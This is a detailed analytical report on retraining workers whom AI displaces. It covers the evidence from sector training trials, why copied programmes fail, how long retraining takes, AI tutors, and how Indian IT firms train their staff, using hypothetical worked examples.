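| Programme | Trainees and industry | People in trials | Effect on earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year Up | Low-income Americans aged 18 to 24 in eight cities; IT and finance | 2,544 | $8,251 (30%) more in year seven |
| Project QUEST | Low-income adults in San Antonio, Texas; mainly health care | About 400 | About $5,000 more in year six |
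| Per Scholas | Low-income adults in the Bronx, New York; IT | 1,143 in two trials | About 15% more, over two years in one trial and ten in the other |
| Other three WorkAdvance sites | Low-income adults in New York, Oklahoma and Ohio; several industries | About 1,900 | No significant effect after four to eight years |

Year Up combines about six months of classes with a six-month internship at a large company. It costs around $28,000 per person, and the companies that take interns have paid more than half of that. By the seventh year, participants earned 30% more than the control group, which implies that the control group earned about $27,500. According to Social Programs That Work, a website that rates evidence on social programmes, the gains showed no sign of shrinking and appeared in nearly all the sites. If the gain stayed at about $8,000 a year, the programme would repay its full cost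 in less than four years after training ended.

Project QUEST pays for adults to attend existing college courses and has counsellors meet them regularly until they qualify. Per Scholas runs its own short courses. Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* rates the programme slightly below Year Up because both Per Scholas trials were at the same site in the Bronx.

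WorkAdvance tested the sector model at four organisations, including Per Scholas. MDRC, which evaluated the project, looked at earnings in 2017 and 2018, four to eight years after people joined. Per Scholas had raised average earnings, while the other three had produced no statistically significant change. There were signs that some organisations had helped more people earn at least $30,000, but none had increased employment.

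Even for the well-known successes Year Up and Project QUEST, the American education department's clearinghouse for evidence finds only one or two positive effects each, and no effect or a negative one on most other measures. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* objects that the clearinghouse applies some of its rules arbitrarily and left out recent reports with more positive long-term results. Some of the clearinghouse's measures also concern education, on which a programme that moves people quickly into work could easily score badly. For someone deciding whether to copy Year Up, seven years of earnings records from 2,544 people are more useful than a count of positive and negative effects.

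### Why copies have often failed

Roodman and Massenkoff found that attempts to reproduce sector programmes have often failed. An early example is the attempt to copy the Center for Employment Training in San Jose, California. In a 1980s trial of 13 programmes for young people who had dropped out of school, only the San Jose programme produced large earnings gains. The government then paid for copies elsewhere, but a second trial found that they did not reproduce the gains.

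Luck explains part of this. Suppose 13 programmes have no effect at all, but chance typically moves each measured result up or down by $1,500 a year. The best of the 13 would still show a gain of about $2,500 on average. Anyone who copies the programme with the best result should therefore expect a smaller gain than it first showed.

Per Scholas passes this test better than San Jose, because it succeeded in two trials. P/PV's *Tuning In to Local Labor Markets* reported on the first, in which people offered a place at one of three programmes, including Per Scholas, earned about 18% more over two years. The second was WorkAdvance. Year Up has had only one large trial, but the results were mostly consistent across its eight sites. Of the ten programmes in Abt Associates' *Summary and Insights from the Ten PACE and HPOG 1.0 Job Training* (2021), only Year Up had a large earnings gain after three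 years. Most of the others helped people complete more courses or certificates but had little effect on their pay.

Experience seems to account for much of the rest. Per Scholas had trained people for IT jobs for years before WorkAdvance. Two of the other organisations were new to sector training, and their results improved for people who joined later. According to Workshift, Roodman and Massenkoff say it can take years to build relationships with employers and learn to follow local demand for skills.

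Chetty and colleagues applied their method to sites and years that no trial had covered, and found that effects varied a lot even within a single organisation's programme. Local vacancies change, staff leave, and a course that suited employers in one year may not suit them three years later.

Making a programme cheaper can also weaken it. Year Up developed a version that uses college instructors and facilities, which costs less and would be easier to expand. Abt Global evaluated this version in two small studies and judged that matching the original's gains would be challenging but might be possible. The college version also had trouble keeping its students, and one of the studies tested a way to keep more of them.

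Roodman and Massenkoff recommend quickly expanding one leading programme for a specific group of workers and rigorously measuring the result. This would test the programme more fairly than most past copies did, because the people who built the original would run the expansion. The Indian and Philippine governments have no local Per Scholas to expand, so they would have to begin with several small programmes and expect most to disappoint.

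### How much depends on choosing the applicants

The trials show that sector programmes do more than pick people who would have done well anyway. Staff screen the applicants first and hold the lottery among those who pass, so the control group is as able and motivated as the trainees. The $8,251 is therefore an effect of Year Up on the people it accepts.

Nobody knows how much the same course would help the people it turns away, because the trials held their lotteries only among applicants who had passed the screen. Suppose that 1,000 people apply, 200 pass the screen, and training raises their pay by $5,000 a year. If the other 800 would gain just as much, opening the course to everyone would multiply its total benefits by five. If they would gain nothing, the average gain for all 1,000 would be $1,000, which is what ordinary programmes achieve. The difference between a sector programme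 and an ordinary course could therefore, in principle, come entirely from whom they admit.

Screeners may also be choosing the wrong people. In a randomised trial of mentoring for women who wanted to move into technology jobs, the mentors tended to choose candidates who would probably have succeeded without help, rather than those who would have gained most from it. A provider that advertises its placement rate has an incentive to do the same, because admitting stronger applicants can raise the rate even if the provider does less for each of them.

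A planner can find out how much the screen matters at little cost. If the pass mark is 60, the programme can use a lottery to admit some applicants who scored between 50 and 59, then compare their gains with those of applicants who passed. If the gains are similar, the mark is too high.

Screening is still useful because a course wastes money on people who can't follow it, and employers will stop dealing with a provider that sends them poor candidates. But when a firm lays off 1,000 testers, a programme that accepts one in five leaves 800 of them without a place. Before applications open, the planner has to decide what to offer those 800.

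### Classroom, workplace and online training

Sector programmes are only one way of organising training. The table sets them beside the alternatives.

| Type | Income while learning | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom course | Usually none | Small average gains in American trials | Employers may not want the skill |
| On-the-job training | A wage | Better than classrooms in the British review | The skill may be of use to one firm only |
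| Apprenticeship | A wage | Promising records but few trials | Places depend on employers |
| Sector programme | Sometimes an allowance | Large gains at the best providers | Hard to copy |
| Online course | Usually from the current job | Very few trials of its effect on pay | Few people finish |

The evidence for training at work is good but not overwhelming. What Works Growth found that training inside firms did better than training in classrooms, and that courses worked better when employers helped to design them and the exercises resembled the job. But a firm that trains someone at work has usually already hired that person, so the comparison between firms and classrooms partly reflects the value of having a job.

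Livia Alfonsi and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling Youth Unemployment*, compared the two more cleanly in a Ugandan trial that offered young people six months of either vocational training or training inside a firm. Both groups learned similar amounts. The firm-trained group benefited sooner, but its advantage faded, while the gains from vocational training came slowly and lasted. This is probably because the vocational trainees had a certificate to show their next employer. A tester whose new skills are tied to one bank's internal systems could be in the same position as the firm-trained Ugandans when the bank cuts its staff.

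Apprentices work for an employer while they study, and earn a wage and usually a qualification. They did comparatively well in the American records that Jacobs and Canedy studied, but employers had chosen them, which may partly explain the result. According to Workshift, Lipson's paper warns that governments can end up paying for apprenticeships that firms would have offered anyway. For a laid-off worker, the larger obstacle is the wage, which employers usually set at a beginner's level.

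Online courses are cheap enough that a small effect could justify them. The average American programme costs $13,000 and raises earnings by $1,000 a year, so a $200 course would match that return with an average gain of $15 a year. If 3% of those who signed up finished, and only they benefited, each would need to gain about $500 a year. That completion rate is realistic. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) found that about 3% of people who joined Harvard's and MIT's free online courses in 2017–18 completed them, as did nearly half of those who had paid for a certificate.

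Such a course could be good value and still help few laid-off workers, because only 30 of 1,000 testers would finish it. Online lessons probably work best as part of a broader programme. In the trial with the mentors, women in another programme built a portfolio of work to show employers, which raised their chance of moving into a technology job by about 45% within four months. The portfolio let employers judge people with no experience in the field, which a certificate of attendance wouldn't do.

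### Trials in low- and middle-income countries

Training in poorer countries has had similarly modest effects on average. McKenzie (2017), in *How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?*, reviewed trials of vocational training, wage subsidies and job search help. He concluded that these policies are much less effective than policymakers assume, and that many have no significant effect on jobs or pay. Vocational training raised employment by a little over two percentage points on average, close to the American figure. His explanation is that urban labour markets in these countries often work reasonably well, so employers and workers find each other without help, and the problem is a shortage of jobs.

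J-PAL's review of 28 studies of vocational training is slightly more encouraging. J-PAL found significant gains in 52% of earnings estimates and 58% of employment estimates taken 13 to 24 months after training. After more than two years, the shares were 38% and 45%. None of the estimates showed significant harm. The lower shares are consistent with gains fading over time, but they don't prove it, since different studies followed people for different periods.

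J-PAL also reports that seven of the twelve programmes with an internship or on-the-job training had positive results, and treats this as a point in favour of combining classes with practice. But that is 58%, the same as the share for employment estimates taken 13 to 24 months after training, so the count doesn't show that the combination works better than classes alone.

*Evaluating the Impact of Job Training Programmes in Latin America* (Ibarrarán and Rosas Shady, 2009), an earlier review of programmes financed by the Inter-American Development Bank, covers that combination. It found that employment rose by zero to five percentage points, and by 6 to 12 points for women in Colombia and Panama. The effects on job quality were usually larger, with trainees more likely to find formal work that came with a contract or health insurance. That matters for India and the Philippines, where a displaced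 support agent may find work quickly but lose the benefits of a formal job. Planners there should measure formal employment and pay separately, because a count of people in work would miss that loss.

In *Learning and Earning*, Pushkar Maitra and Subha Mani (2017) tested a subsidised six-month course in stitching and tailoring for women from poor households in Delhi. Six months after the course, women offered a place were six percentage points more likely to be employed and earned 150% more than the control group, and the gains were still there a year later. The percentage gain in earnings is so large because most of the control group had no paid work, so their average earnings were tiny. The trial shows that a vocational course in an Indian city can have lasting effects. The result may not carry over to jobs like business analysis, which depend on being hired by an employer such as a bank,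 because a tailor can start work at home with a sewing machine.

### Whether the results carry over to laid-off technology staff

The successful American programmes moved people into a better-paid industry, but software staff already work in a well-paid one. Year Up took young people whose likely alternative was a job paying $27,500 and got them into office jobs that paid considerably more. Most of the occupations that a laid-off tester with eight years' experience could enter in a few months pay less than her old job. Roodman and Massenkoff warn that the programmes are not designed for skilled professionals. Such people may need years of retraining to recover their former incomes.

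The industries have also changed since the trials. Per Scholas trains people for IT support, and Year Up for IT and finance. The trials that Chetty and colleagues used as benchmarks took place between 2000 and 2019, when those industries were hiring many beginners. AI is now taking over first-line IT support. If a new trial of Per Scholas started today, the same teaching could produce a much smaller gain, because placement works only where employers have vacancies.

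Call centre and back-office workers are more like the people in the trials. Many are young, earn modest pay and have few specialised skills, so a move into healthcare administration or bank operations could raise their pay in the way Katz and colleagues describe. They are also better educated than the typical American trainee, which should make the courses easier to fill. But there may not be enough of these jobs, since BPO firms have few of their own.

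The trials give stronger support for the way sector programmes are organised than for any particular estimate of their effect. In Bengaluru, a provider could ask ten capability centres how many analysts they expect to hire next year, teach what those centres need, and train no more people than the centres promise to interview. If the centres won't make that promise, the planner learns after only ten meetings that the course would fail.

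Software staff may need less of the support and basic teaching that make Year Up expensive. Suppose a course for business analysts costs ₹300,000, including lost wages, and leads to a job that lasts four years. If the course raises average pay by ₹10,000 a month, counting trainees who never get the job, it repays its cost in two and a half years. If the average gain is only ₹6,000, repayment would take 4.2 years, longer than the job lasts. Nobody has run a randomised trial that shows which gain to expect for laid-off Indian software staff, so the first group of trainees should be small and chosen by lottery.

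## Estimating how long retraining takes

Laid-off testers who take a six-month course still have to find a job and then work their way back up to their old pay, which usually takes much longer than the course. Nobody seems to have measured how long these stages take for Indian or Philippine technology workers, so the durations below are mostly American.

### Finishing the course and finding a job

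The typical course in the trials that Roodman and Massenkoff reviewed lasted six months, and Per Scholas teaches its IT course in 15 weeks. What Works Growth concluded that programmes under six months, and probably under four, work better for less formal training, while longer ones can raise employment when they teach demanding skills. A short course suits a tester who needs a new testing tool, but a tester who has to learn how a bank approves loans and reports to its regulator needs a longer one.

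*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) uses American WIOA records to estimate the yearly rate at which displaced workers complete training and find work. Dividing 12 months by this rate gives the average time it takes, if the rate stays constant. The last column of the table comes from a separate survey of displaced workers in January 2024.

| Age | Yearly rate | Average time to finish and be in work | Share who had left the labour force |
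|---|---|---|---|
| 20–34 | 1.37 | 8.8 months | 4% |
| 35–54 | 1.27 | 9.4 months | 6% |
| 55–67 | 1.07 | 11.2 months | 18% |

These times are probably optimistic for a mass layoff, because people who enrol in training are keener than average and the records come from a system without long queues. Levy Yeyati models what happens when many people need the same instructors, places and vacancies. Let *U* be the number of people in the system and *Z* the most it can return to work in a year. With his average rate of 1.26, the time each person needs is:

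years = *x* ÷ (1.26 × (1 − e^−*x*)), where *x* = 1.26 × *U* ÷ *Z*

If a retraining system can handle 1,000 people a year and has 100 in it, people take an average of 10 months to get through it. With 800 people in it the average is 15 months, and with 2,000 it is 26 months. The course is the same length in all three cases, so people spend the extra months waiting.

Long waits also make people give up. In Levy Yeyati's main scenario, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26% when AI spreads through the economy in 4.4 years instead of 14.6, even though it automates the same total amount of work. The size of the increase is very uncertain because he assumed both the capacity of the system and the share of work that AI eventually automates. The link between long waits and giving up is more convincing, and it gives a firm planning to lay off 1,000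 testers a reason to spread the layoffs over a year.

Help with job search shortens the second stage a little. *Evaluating the Impact of Rhode Island's Self-Sustaining Reemployment Services and Eligibility Assessment* (Li, Pearson-Merkowitz and Yokum, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 23,549 people claiming unemployment benefit. The state called some of them in for help with finding work and a check that they still qualified for benefit. The people selected spent nearly two weeks less on benefit, and their employment rate was 1.5 percentage points higher. Two weeks is small compared with a nine-month wait, but this service is much less intensive than a course.

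### Earnings lost while training

Trainees earn less than other jobseekers at first, because they are studying while the others work. In the first randomised trial of Per Scholas, trainees earned less than the control group during the course but 32% more in the second year ($19,343 against $14,680), according to the *Per Scholas evidence summary*. Their 15% gain over the two years together was not statistically significant. So even a short course at one of the best providers took most of two years to pay off for its trainees.

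Longer study delays the gain further. Leung and Pei (2023), in *Further Education During Unemployment*, matched unemployed people in Ohio who enrolled in college with similar people who didn't. The students earned less than the others for the first two years and 6% more in the third and fourth.

Some retrained workers don't catch up within the period researchers observe. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) describes an evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. For the first couple of years, participants were much less likely to have a job than similar displaced workers, and after four years they still earned slightly less. Because this was a matched comparison, the results may partly reflect people with poor prospects being more likely to join. But a national randomised trial of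 WIOA's predecessor also found that its training services did not raise pay or employment within 30 months of enrolment.

The lost earnings matter most to people without savings. Someone supporting parents and children on a call-centre salary may turn down a good nine-month course and take the first job on offer because the family can't go that long without income.

### Getting back to the old pay

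In a classic 1993 study of Pennsylvania workers with at least six years in their jobs, Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan found that those who left struggling firms were still earning about 25% less than expected some six years later. *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) explains that most of the loss comes from lower pay in the new job rather than from time out of work. A course that gets someone into work sooner therefore addresses the smaller part of the loss.

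*Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses* (Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury, 2020) studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the 2008–09 recession. Their hourly pay fell when they were laid off and recovered slowly, even though 70% of them moved to employers that generally paid as well as the old one or better. More than half of the fall in wages came from losing a job in which the worker and employer were well matched.

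A tester with eight years at one firm has a lot of this kind of value. She knows which of the client's systems fail at the end of the month and whom to call when they do, and no other employer will pay for that knowledge.

Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan also found, using Washington State records from an earlier period, that a year of community college raised the long-term pay of displaced men by about 9% and of displaced women by about 13%. A worker who has lost a quarter of her pay needs a 33% raise to recover it. If each year of study adds the same percentage, that would take about 3.3 years of study for men and 2.4 for women. A 6% gain, like the one in Ohio, would recover less than a fifth of the loss.

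These figures support Roodman and Massenkoff's warning about skilled professionals, which Workshift reported. *Policies to reduce high-tenured displaced workers' earnings losses through retraining*, published by Brookings, argues that long study can give these workers about the same financial return as college gives young people, if they have the schooling and interest to complete demanding courses. American programmes don't fund courses that long.

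People on low pay have less income to recover after retraining. The Per Scholas trainees had earned an average of $10,833 in the year before they joined, so almost any steady IT job took them past their old income. After the same course, a call-centre agent with a year's experience can expect to match her old salary in her first new job, while a test manager may take five years.

Age affects whether retraining is worth starting more than how long it takes. In Levy Yeyati's estimates, workers over 55 need only about two and a half months more training than those under 35. But a 30-year-old who takes five years to regain her old pay has decades left to benefit, while a 57-year-old may retire before regaining it. Jacobs and Canedy found that the share of participants with a good result declined with age. The true decline is probably steeper, because they could score only people who found work.

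### How far AI moves during a course

The new job can also change while people are training for it. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on software tasks whose results are easy to check. If the trend continues, the horizon will grow by a factor of 2^(*m* ÷ 3.6) during a course of *m* months.

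| Time between enrolling and starting work | Growth in the length of task AI can complete |
|---|---|
| 15 weeks | 1.9 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times |
| 9.5 months | 6.2 times |
| 2 years | about 100 times |

By this arithmetic, a model that handles 27-hour tasks when a course begins would handle tasks of about 86 hours, or two working weeks, when it ends. The two-year figure mainly shows how little anyone can predict about checkable software work that far ahead. A longer horizon also doesn't lead directly to lost jobs, since someone still has to find the failures of a model that succeeds half the time.

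The table is discouraging for a course on one particular tool. When a trainee finishes a six-month course, the lessons from the first month are five months old, and AI's horizon has grown 2.6 times since they were taught. Lessons from the last month are nearly current. The simplest response is to teach the tools at the end, rewrite that part for every group, and spend the earlier months on things that change slowly.

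METR's results also suggest where AI improves slowly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR staff asked models to invent new tests for AI and found none of them useful, and that models did worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics because a computer can mark the answer. That kind of training is harder to apply where success is vague or takes months to show.

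For a future business analyst at a bank, the more durable skills would include finding out what a department needs when its manager describes it badly, noticing that two teams mean different things by "active customer", and deciding which faults could lead to the bank losing its licence. Writing test scripts and converting requirements into a standard template are less durable skills. Models are improving on open-ended work too, so the durable skills are likely to hold their value for longer but may not last a whole career.

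Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give planners a reason to worry less about the table. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed at which people and organisations change limits its effect on society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. However capable an AI model is, a bank has to check the new system, satisfy its regulator and reorganise its departments before the model can replace an analyst.

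The argument seems stronger for the analyst's job than for her old one as a tester. A bank that wants cheaper testing can ask its supplier for a lower price without reorganising itself. Clients of Indian firms had already saved 25–40% this way about three years after ChatGPT appeared. Slow organisations protect jobs inside them better than jobs at their contractors, which is a reason to prefer courses that lead to work at the client or at a capability centre. A planner can use METR's pace for the tools in the curriculum and a slower one for the job itself.

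### Whether AI can shorten the learning

The most encouraging evidence comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. During chats with customers, the assistant suggested replies based on what the company's best agents had written. It raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 15% on average, and agents with two months' experience who used it did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't.

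Some of this was real learning. During unexpected outages, agents who had used the tool still worked faster than they had before it arrived. The company didn't introduce the tool at random, but agents who got it later served as a comparison for those who got it earlier.

With the assistant, these agents learned in two months what otherwise took six, but they were improving at a job they already had. People entering a new occupation may not save as much time. The assistant worked because the company had records of thousands of good answers, and few banks have a comparable archive of good decisions by business analysts. Faster training also helps less if the tool reduces the number of job openings. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* reviews the wider research and finds that beginners usually gain the most from AI, with notable exceptions.

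Better output with AI doesn't prove that the worker has learned anything. Maier and colleagues pooled 23 studies of coding assistants and found a moderate gain in productivity, 0.33 standard deviations, but no statistically significant gain in learning, according to The Commonplace (2026). For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a small randomised trial at Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used. Those with an AI assistant weren't significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz about the library afterwards, compared with 67% for those who wrote the code themselves. People who asked the assistant to explain things scored higher than people who had it do the work.

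The trial measured knowledge soon after a single session, so it can't show whether the gap would last. A longer experiment suggests it might, at least for beginners. The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026) describes a three-month randomised trial by David Autor and colleagues, which tested AI with 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms. AI raised the quality of work by about a third of a standard deviation, and junior lawyers gained most while they had the tool. After the researchers took it away, almost all of the remaining advantage belonged to the senior lawyers, who already knew enough to learn from what the AI produced.

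A displaced tester is experienced in testing but a beginner in banking, so she can probably use AI to speed up the technical parts of the course and should do the first banking exercises without it.

Trials of AI tutors gave mixed results in 2026. The table shows how far each effect on test scores or grades would move a student who starts in the middle of the class.

| Trial | Design | Result | Middle student moves to |
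|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Eight weeks with Google's Gemini tutor in lessons led by teachers | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations | 60th percentile |
| Tennessee, United States | Khan Academy's exercises in 18 middle schools, with and without an AI tutor | Small gains, about the same with or without the tutor | Little change |
| A US university | Access to a tutor in some sections of the same course, across 30 instructors | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations | 36th percentile |

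*Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) estimates that the gain is worth more than a year of normal progress. Stronger pupils gained most. Google DeepMind makes the tutor, so it has an interest in the result. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) found that pupils in Tennessee seldom used their tutor, which may be why it added so little. The university result comes from *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026). Students there may have let the tutor do work that they needed to do themselves, as some of the programmers did.

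Teachers ran the sessions in the one trial with a large gain, so a planner who wants an AI tutor should budget for staff to lead its use. None of the three trials involved adults changing occupation. Until one does, it would be unwise to shorten a six-month course because it includes an AI tutor, although a provider could test a shorter course with one group and keep the full length for another.

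### A timetable for one tester

A hypothetical manual tester in Bengaluru earned ₹75,000 a month when her firm laid her off. She could find an ordinary job at ₹40,000 after four months of searching. Instead, she trains as a business analyst for banks, a job that starts at ₹65,000, with pay rising 4% a year faster than prices. The table leaves out severance pay and any other support.

| Months since the layoff | What happens | Monthly pay |
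|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | She compares jobs, passes the screening and waits for the course to start | None |
| 1–7 | She takes the course, with banking first and AI tools in the last six weeks | None |
| 7–11 | She looks for an analyst's job | None |
| 11 | She starts work | ₹65,000 |
| 23 | She has made up what she gave up by not taking the ordinary job | ₹68,000 |
| 55 | Her pay reaches its old level, after allowing for inflation | ₹75,000 |

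Her ten months of study and job search are close to the American average. Compared with taking the ordinary job, she gives up seven months' pay, or ₹280,000, and pays a course fee of ₹20,000. She then earns ₹25,000 a month more, so she recovers the total of ₹300,000 in a year.

She takes far longer to get back to her old pay, reaching it four years and seven months after the layoff, when she has been an analyst for 44 months. By then she will have earned about ₹1.05 million less than if she had kept her old job, which is 14 months of her former salary. If an analyst's job lasts 48 months before AI changes it too much, as assumed in the earlier destination table, she may earn her old salary for only four months before she has to retrain again.

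She can shorten the early stages more easily than the later ones. If she chooses a course during her notice period and begins applying for jobs two months before the course ends, she could start work in month 8 instead of month 11 and earn ₹195,000 more, nearly ten times the course fee. A planner can make this possible by opening course applications before the layoffs take effect and arranging job interviews during the course.

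She should also decide before she enrols when she will give up looking for an analyst's job, while she can still calmly compare this route with the field technician's course, which has better odds. By the earlier estimate, only 40% of testers on this route get an analyst's job. If she has no offer by month 12 and takes the ordinary job then, she has lost ₹340,000, or eight and a half months of that job's pay. Each further month of searching costs her another ₹40,000.

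## Retraining staff inside companies

The tester in that timetable would lose much less if she changed occupation while still employed, because her salary would continue during the course and she wouldn't have to find a new employer afterwards. But her employer has to be willing to train her, and firms often turn down training that is worth far more than it costs.

### Why firms train too little

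*Human Capital* (1964), by the economist Gary Becker, distinguishes specific skills, which are useful at only one firm, from general skills, which are useful at many. Knowing an employer's in-house software is a specific skill, while connecting an AI model to a database is a general one. If a firm teaches a worker a general skill, competitors will offer her a wage that reflects it, and the firm must match that wage or lose her. In a fully competitive labour market the worker gets the whole benefit, so the firm has no reason to pay for the training. She would have to pay for it herself, for example by accepting a lower wage during training, and many workers can't afford that.

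In the late 1990s Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke asked why some firms pay for general training anyway, as German companies do for apprentices. They argued that training often raises a worker's pay by less than it raises the value of her work. Changing jobs takes effort, and other employers can't easily tell how good she is. The firm keeps the difference for as long as she stays:

firm's gain = (extra value of her work − extra pay) × time she stays − cost of training

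For example, a course might cost the employer ₹300,000 and raise the value of the worker's output by ₹25,000 a month for three years, until the skill goes out of date. If the firm has to raise her pay by ₹15,000 a month, it keeps ₹10,000 a month. The table shows how staff turnover affects the firm's average return.

| Trained staff who leave each year | Return per trainee over three years | Return minus cost |
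|---|---|---|
| None | ₹360,000 | ₹60,000 |
| 12.6%, the rate at Infosys in FY26 | ₹296,000 | −₹4,000 |
| 25% | ₹241,000 | −₹59,000 |

The course creates ₹900,000 of value in every row, three times its cost, because the worker keeps her skill when she leaves. But the firm loses money in the last two rows, while a rival that hires her benefits without paying for the course. Trained staff may also leave faster than average, since competitors are advertising for the skills they just learned.

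Services firms can avoid part of this cost by training people on the bench, between projects. If ₹200,000 of the ₹300,000 is lost billings, the same course costs ₹100,000 on the bench, and training is profitable in every row. But bench time has been getting shorter. According to Fierce Network's *TCS layoffs signal AI-driven shift in India's IT industry*, TCS introduced a rule in 2025 that staff must have at least 225 billable days a year and spend no more than 35 days on the bench. Thirty-five working days is seven weeks, enough to learn a new tool but not a new occupation.

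Firms may also use training to identify able workers. In a 2001 study, David Autor examined why American temporary-work agencies gave free computer courses to people who could leave at any time. He concluded that the courses attracted more able applicants and let the agencies judge them before clients did. An Indian services firm can also judge workers through its own courses, which gives it a reason to train more people than it has posts for.

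### How much training employers give

Mishra and colleagues asked Indian IT firms what share of their staff had received AI-related training in the previous 12 months.

| Share of staff trained | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Under 10% | 39% |
| 10–25% | 48% |
| 26–50% | 7% |
| More than half | 4% |

If each firm was near the middle of the range it reported, the average firm trained about 16% of its staff and at that rate would need about six years to train everyone once. The share of all IT workers trained is probably higher, because the largest employers report training most of their staff and each gave only one or two of the survey answers.

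Much of this training may have been very light. Although 98% of the firms had trained at least one person, only 51% said they were already raising awareness of AI and helping staff adopt it. Some firms probably counted a short briefing or an online module as training.

When asked about obstacles, 70% of firms chose a shortage of skilled people and 68% chose high cost and uncertain returns. Mishra and colleagues describe the first as a shortage of trainers, but the questionnaire offered the wider option of "not finding enough people with necessary talent and skills", so some firms may have meant recruits. Becker's argument predicts the concern about cost and returns. Firms also mentioned ethical, legal and reputational risks (59%) and said that their organisation or its staff weren't ready (44%).

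About two-thirds of firms relied on in-house programmes. The most common priority, at 67%, was writing prompts and using generative AI. Running language-model systems and helping an organisation adopt AI were much less common priorities. These courses help people who are keeping their jobs, so most of what Indian firms call reskilling is upskilling.

European and American employers also train selectively. In Eurostat's 2020 survey, about two-thirds of EU firms with ten or more workers provided some training, and about two in five workers attended a course. Firms that provided none most often said their staff already had the skills they needed. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics ran its most detailed training survey in 1995, at establishments with 50 or more employees. Workers there received about 45 hours of training in six months, but only 13 of those hours were formal, and the rest were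 informal training on the job. Neither survey covers generative AI, so both are better evidence of how firms usually train than of how firms are responding to it now.

### How an employer can organise it

In a hypothetical testing department of 400 people, the manager can use the task list from the exposure calculation to sort staff into those who will use AI in their current jobs, those who will build and maintain AI tools for the others, and those whose jobs will end. The table assumes 40 hours of training a week.

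| Group | People | Training for each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will use AI | 250 | 1 week | 10,000 |
| Will build with AI | 50 | 12 weeks | 24,000 |
| Role will end | 100 | 24 weeks | 96,000 |

The people whose roles are ending need 74% of the training hours. If the firm trains only the first group, it can truthfully report that it has trained 63% of the department, although it has provided less than 8% of the hours needed.

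The next problem is that the full plan takes 130,000 paid hours, about 18% of the department's annual working hours. Project managers who are responsible for billings will send whoever they can most easily spare, so the training hours need their own budget. Evening classes may cost less, but they exclude people with children or second jobs, and tired people learn less.

Good trainers are expensive because clients want their time too. In the earlier staffing example, the firm billed a senior at $55 an hour. If she spends half her time for 12 weeks teaching 15 colleagues, the firm loses $13,200 in billings, or $880 per trainee. An outside trainer may cost less but won't know the firm's clients. A firm can buy the technical lessons and have its own seniors set and mark the exercises.

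Trainees then need real work, preferably within weeks. Clients paying by the hour will object to paying for a beginner, so fixed-price projects and the firm's own internal systems are the easiest places to start. The firm can pair each trainee with someone experienced and charge nothing for the trainee's first month. Before the course starts, the managers of the new posts should interview the 100 people whose roles are ending.

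Because an employer can't train everyone at once, it can check the results cheaply by drawing lots to decide which of the 250 future users train first. Six months later, it can compare their work, days billed, pay and departures with those of the people still waiting. The second group should wait until then, or there will be no untrained group left to compare. With 125 people in each group, only fairly large differences will stand out from chance.

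### What the companies' figures measure

Infosys announced in April 2024 that it had trained about 250,000 employees in generative AI, nearly four in five of its staff. It sorts them into three levels, "AI aware", "AI builder" and "AI master", and the first two resemble the users and builders in the example. The levels describe what people have learned, so a tester can become AI aware and keep doing the same testing.

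TCS reports far more detail. Its staff spent 69 million hours learning in FY26, or about 118 hours each, and the total was 23% higher than the year before. According to TCS's *Best in Class Talent Management*, junior staff averaged over 150 hours, middle grades 82 to 93 and senior grades about 80. The junior figure probably includes the initial training of new graduates. Even so, the grades where TCS has made most of its job cuts spent little more than half as long learning as the juniors did.

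TCS has described one of its main AI figures in two ways. In its FY26 results, TCS listed more than 270,000 "with higher proficiency in AI/ML", which reads as a number of people. Its annual report gives the figure as the number of higher-order AI skills that staff acquired. One person can acquire several skills, so the number of people could be much smaller. The company also counts 80,000 interactions with its AI learning coach, about one for every seven employees.

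Evidence of changed work would include how many people moved to a different occupation, what they now earn and whether clients pay for their new skills. TCS comes closest to providing it. Malik (2026) reports in *TCS to hire 80% of new workforce with digital, AI skills* that AI work reached 10% of the company's revenue in July to September 2026. That shows the company's work is changing, but not that retrained staff are doing it. Of the roughly 4,500 people TCS added that quarter, 25–30% were AI specialists and about 80% had newer digital skills. The chief operating officer said such people were available in the market, and a firm that can hire them has less need to retrain its own staff.

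TCS's pay figures don't show whether AI training pays, either. *TCS announces annual salary hikes, prioritises AI skills* (Shinde, 2026) reports double-digit rises for top performers from April 2026, but the company raised pay in every grade. To find out, TCS would need to compare trained staff with similar untrained staff.

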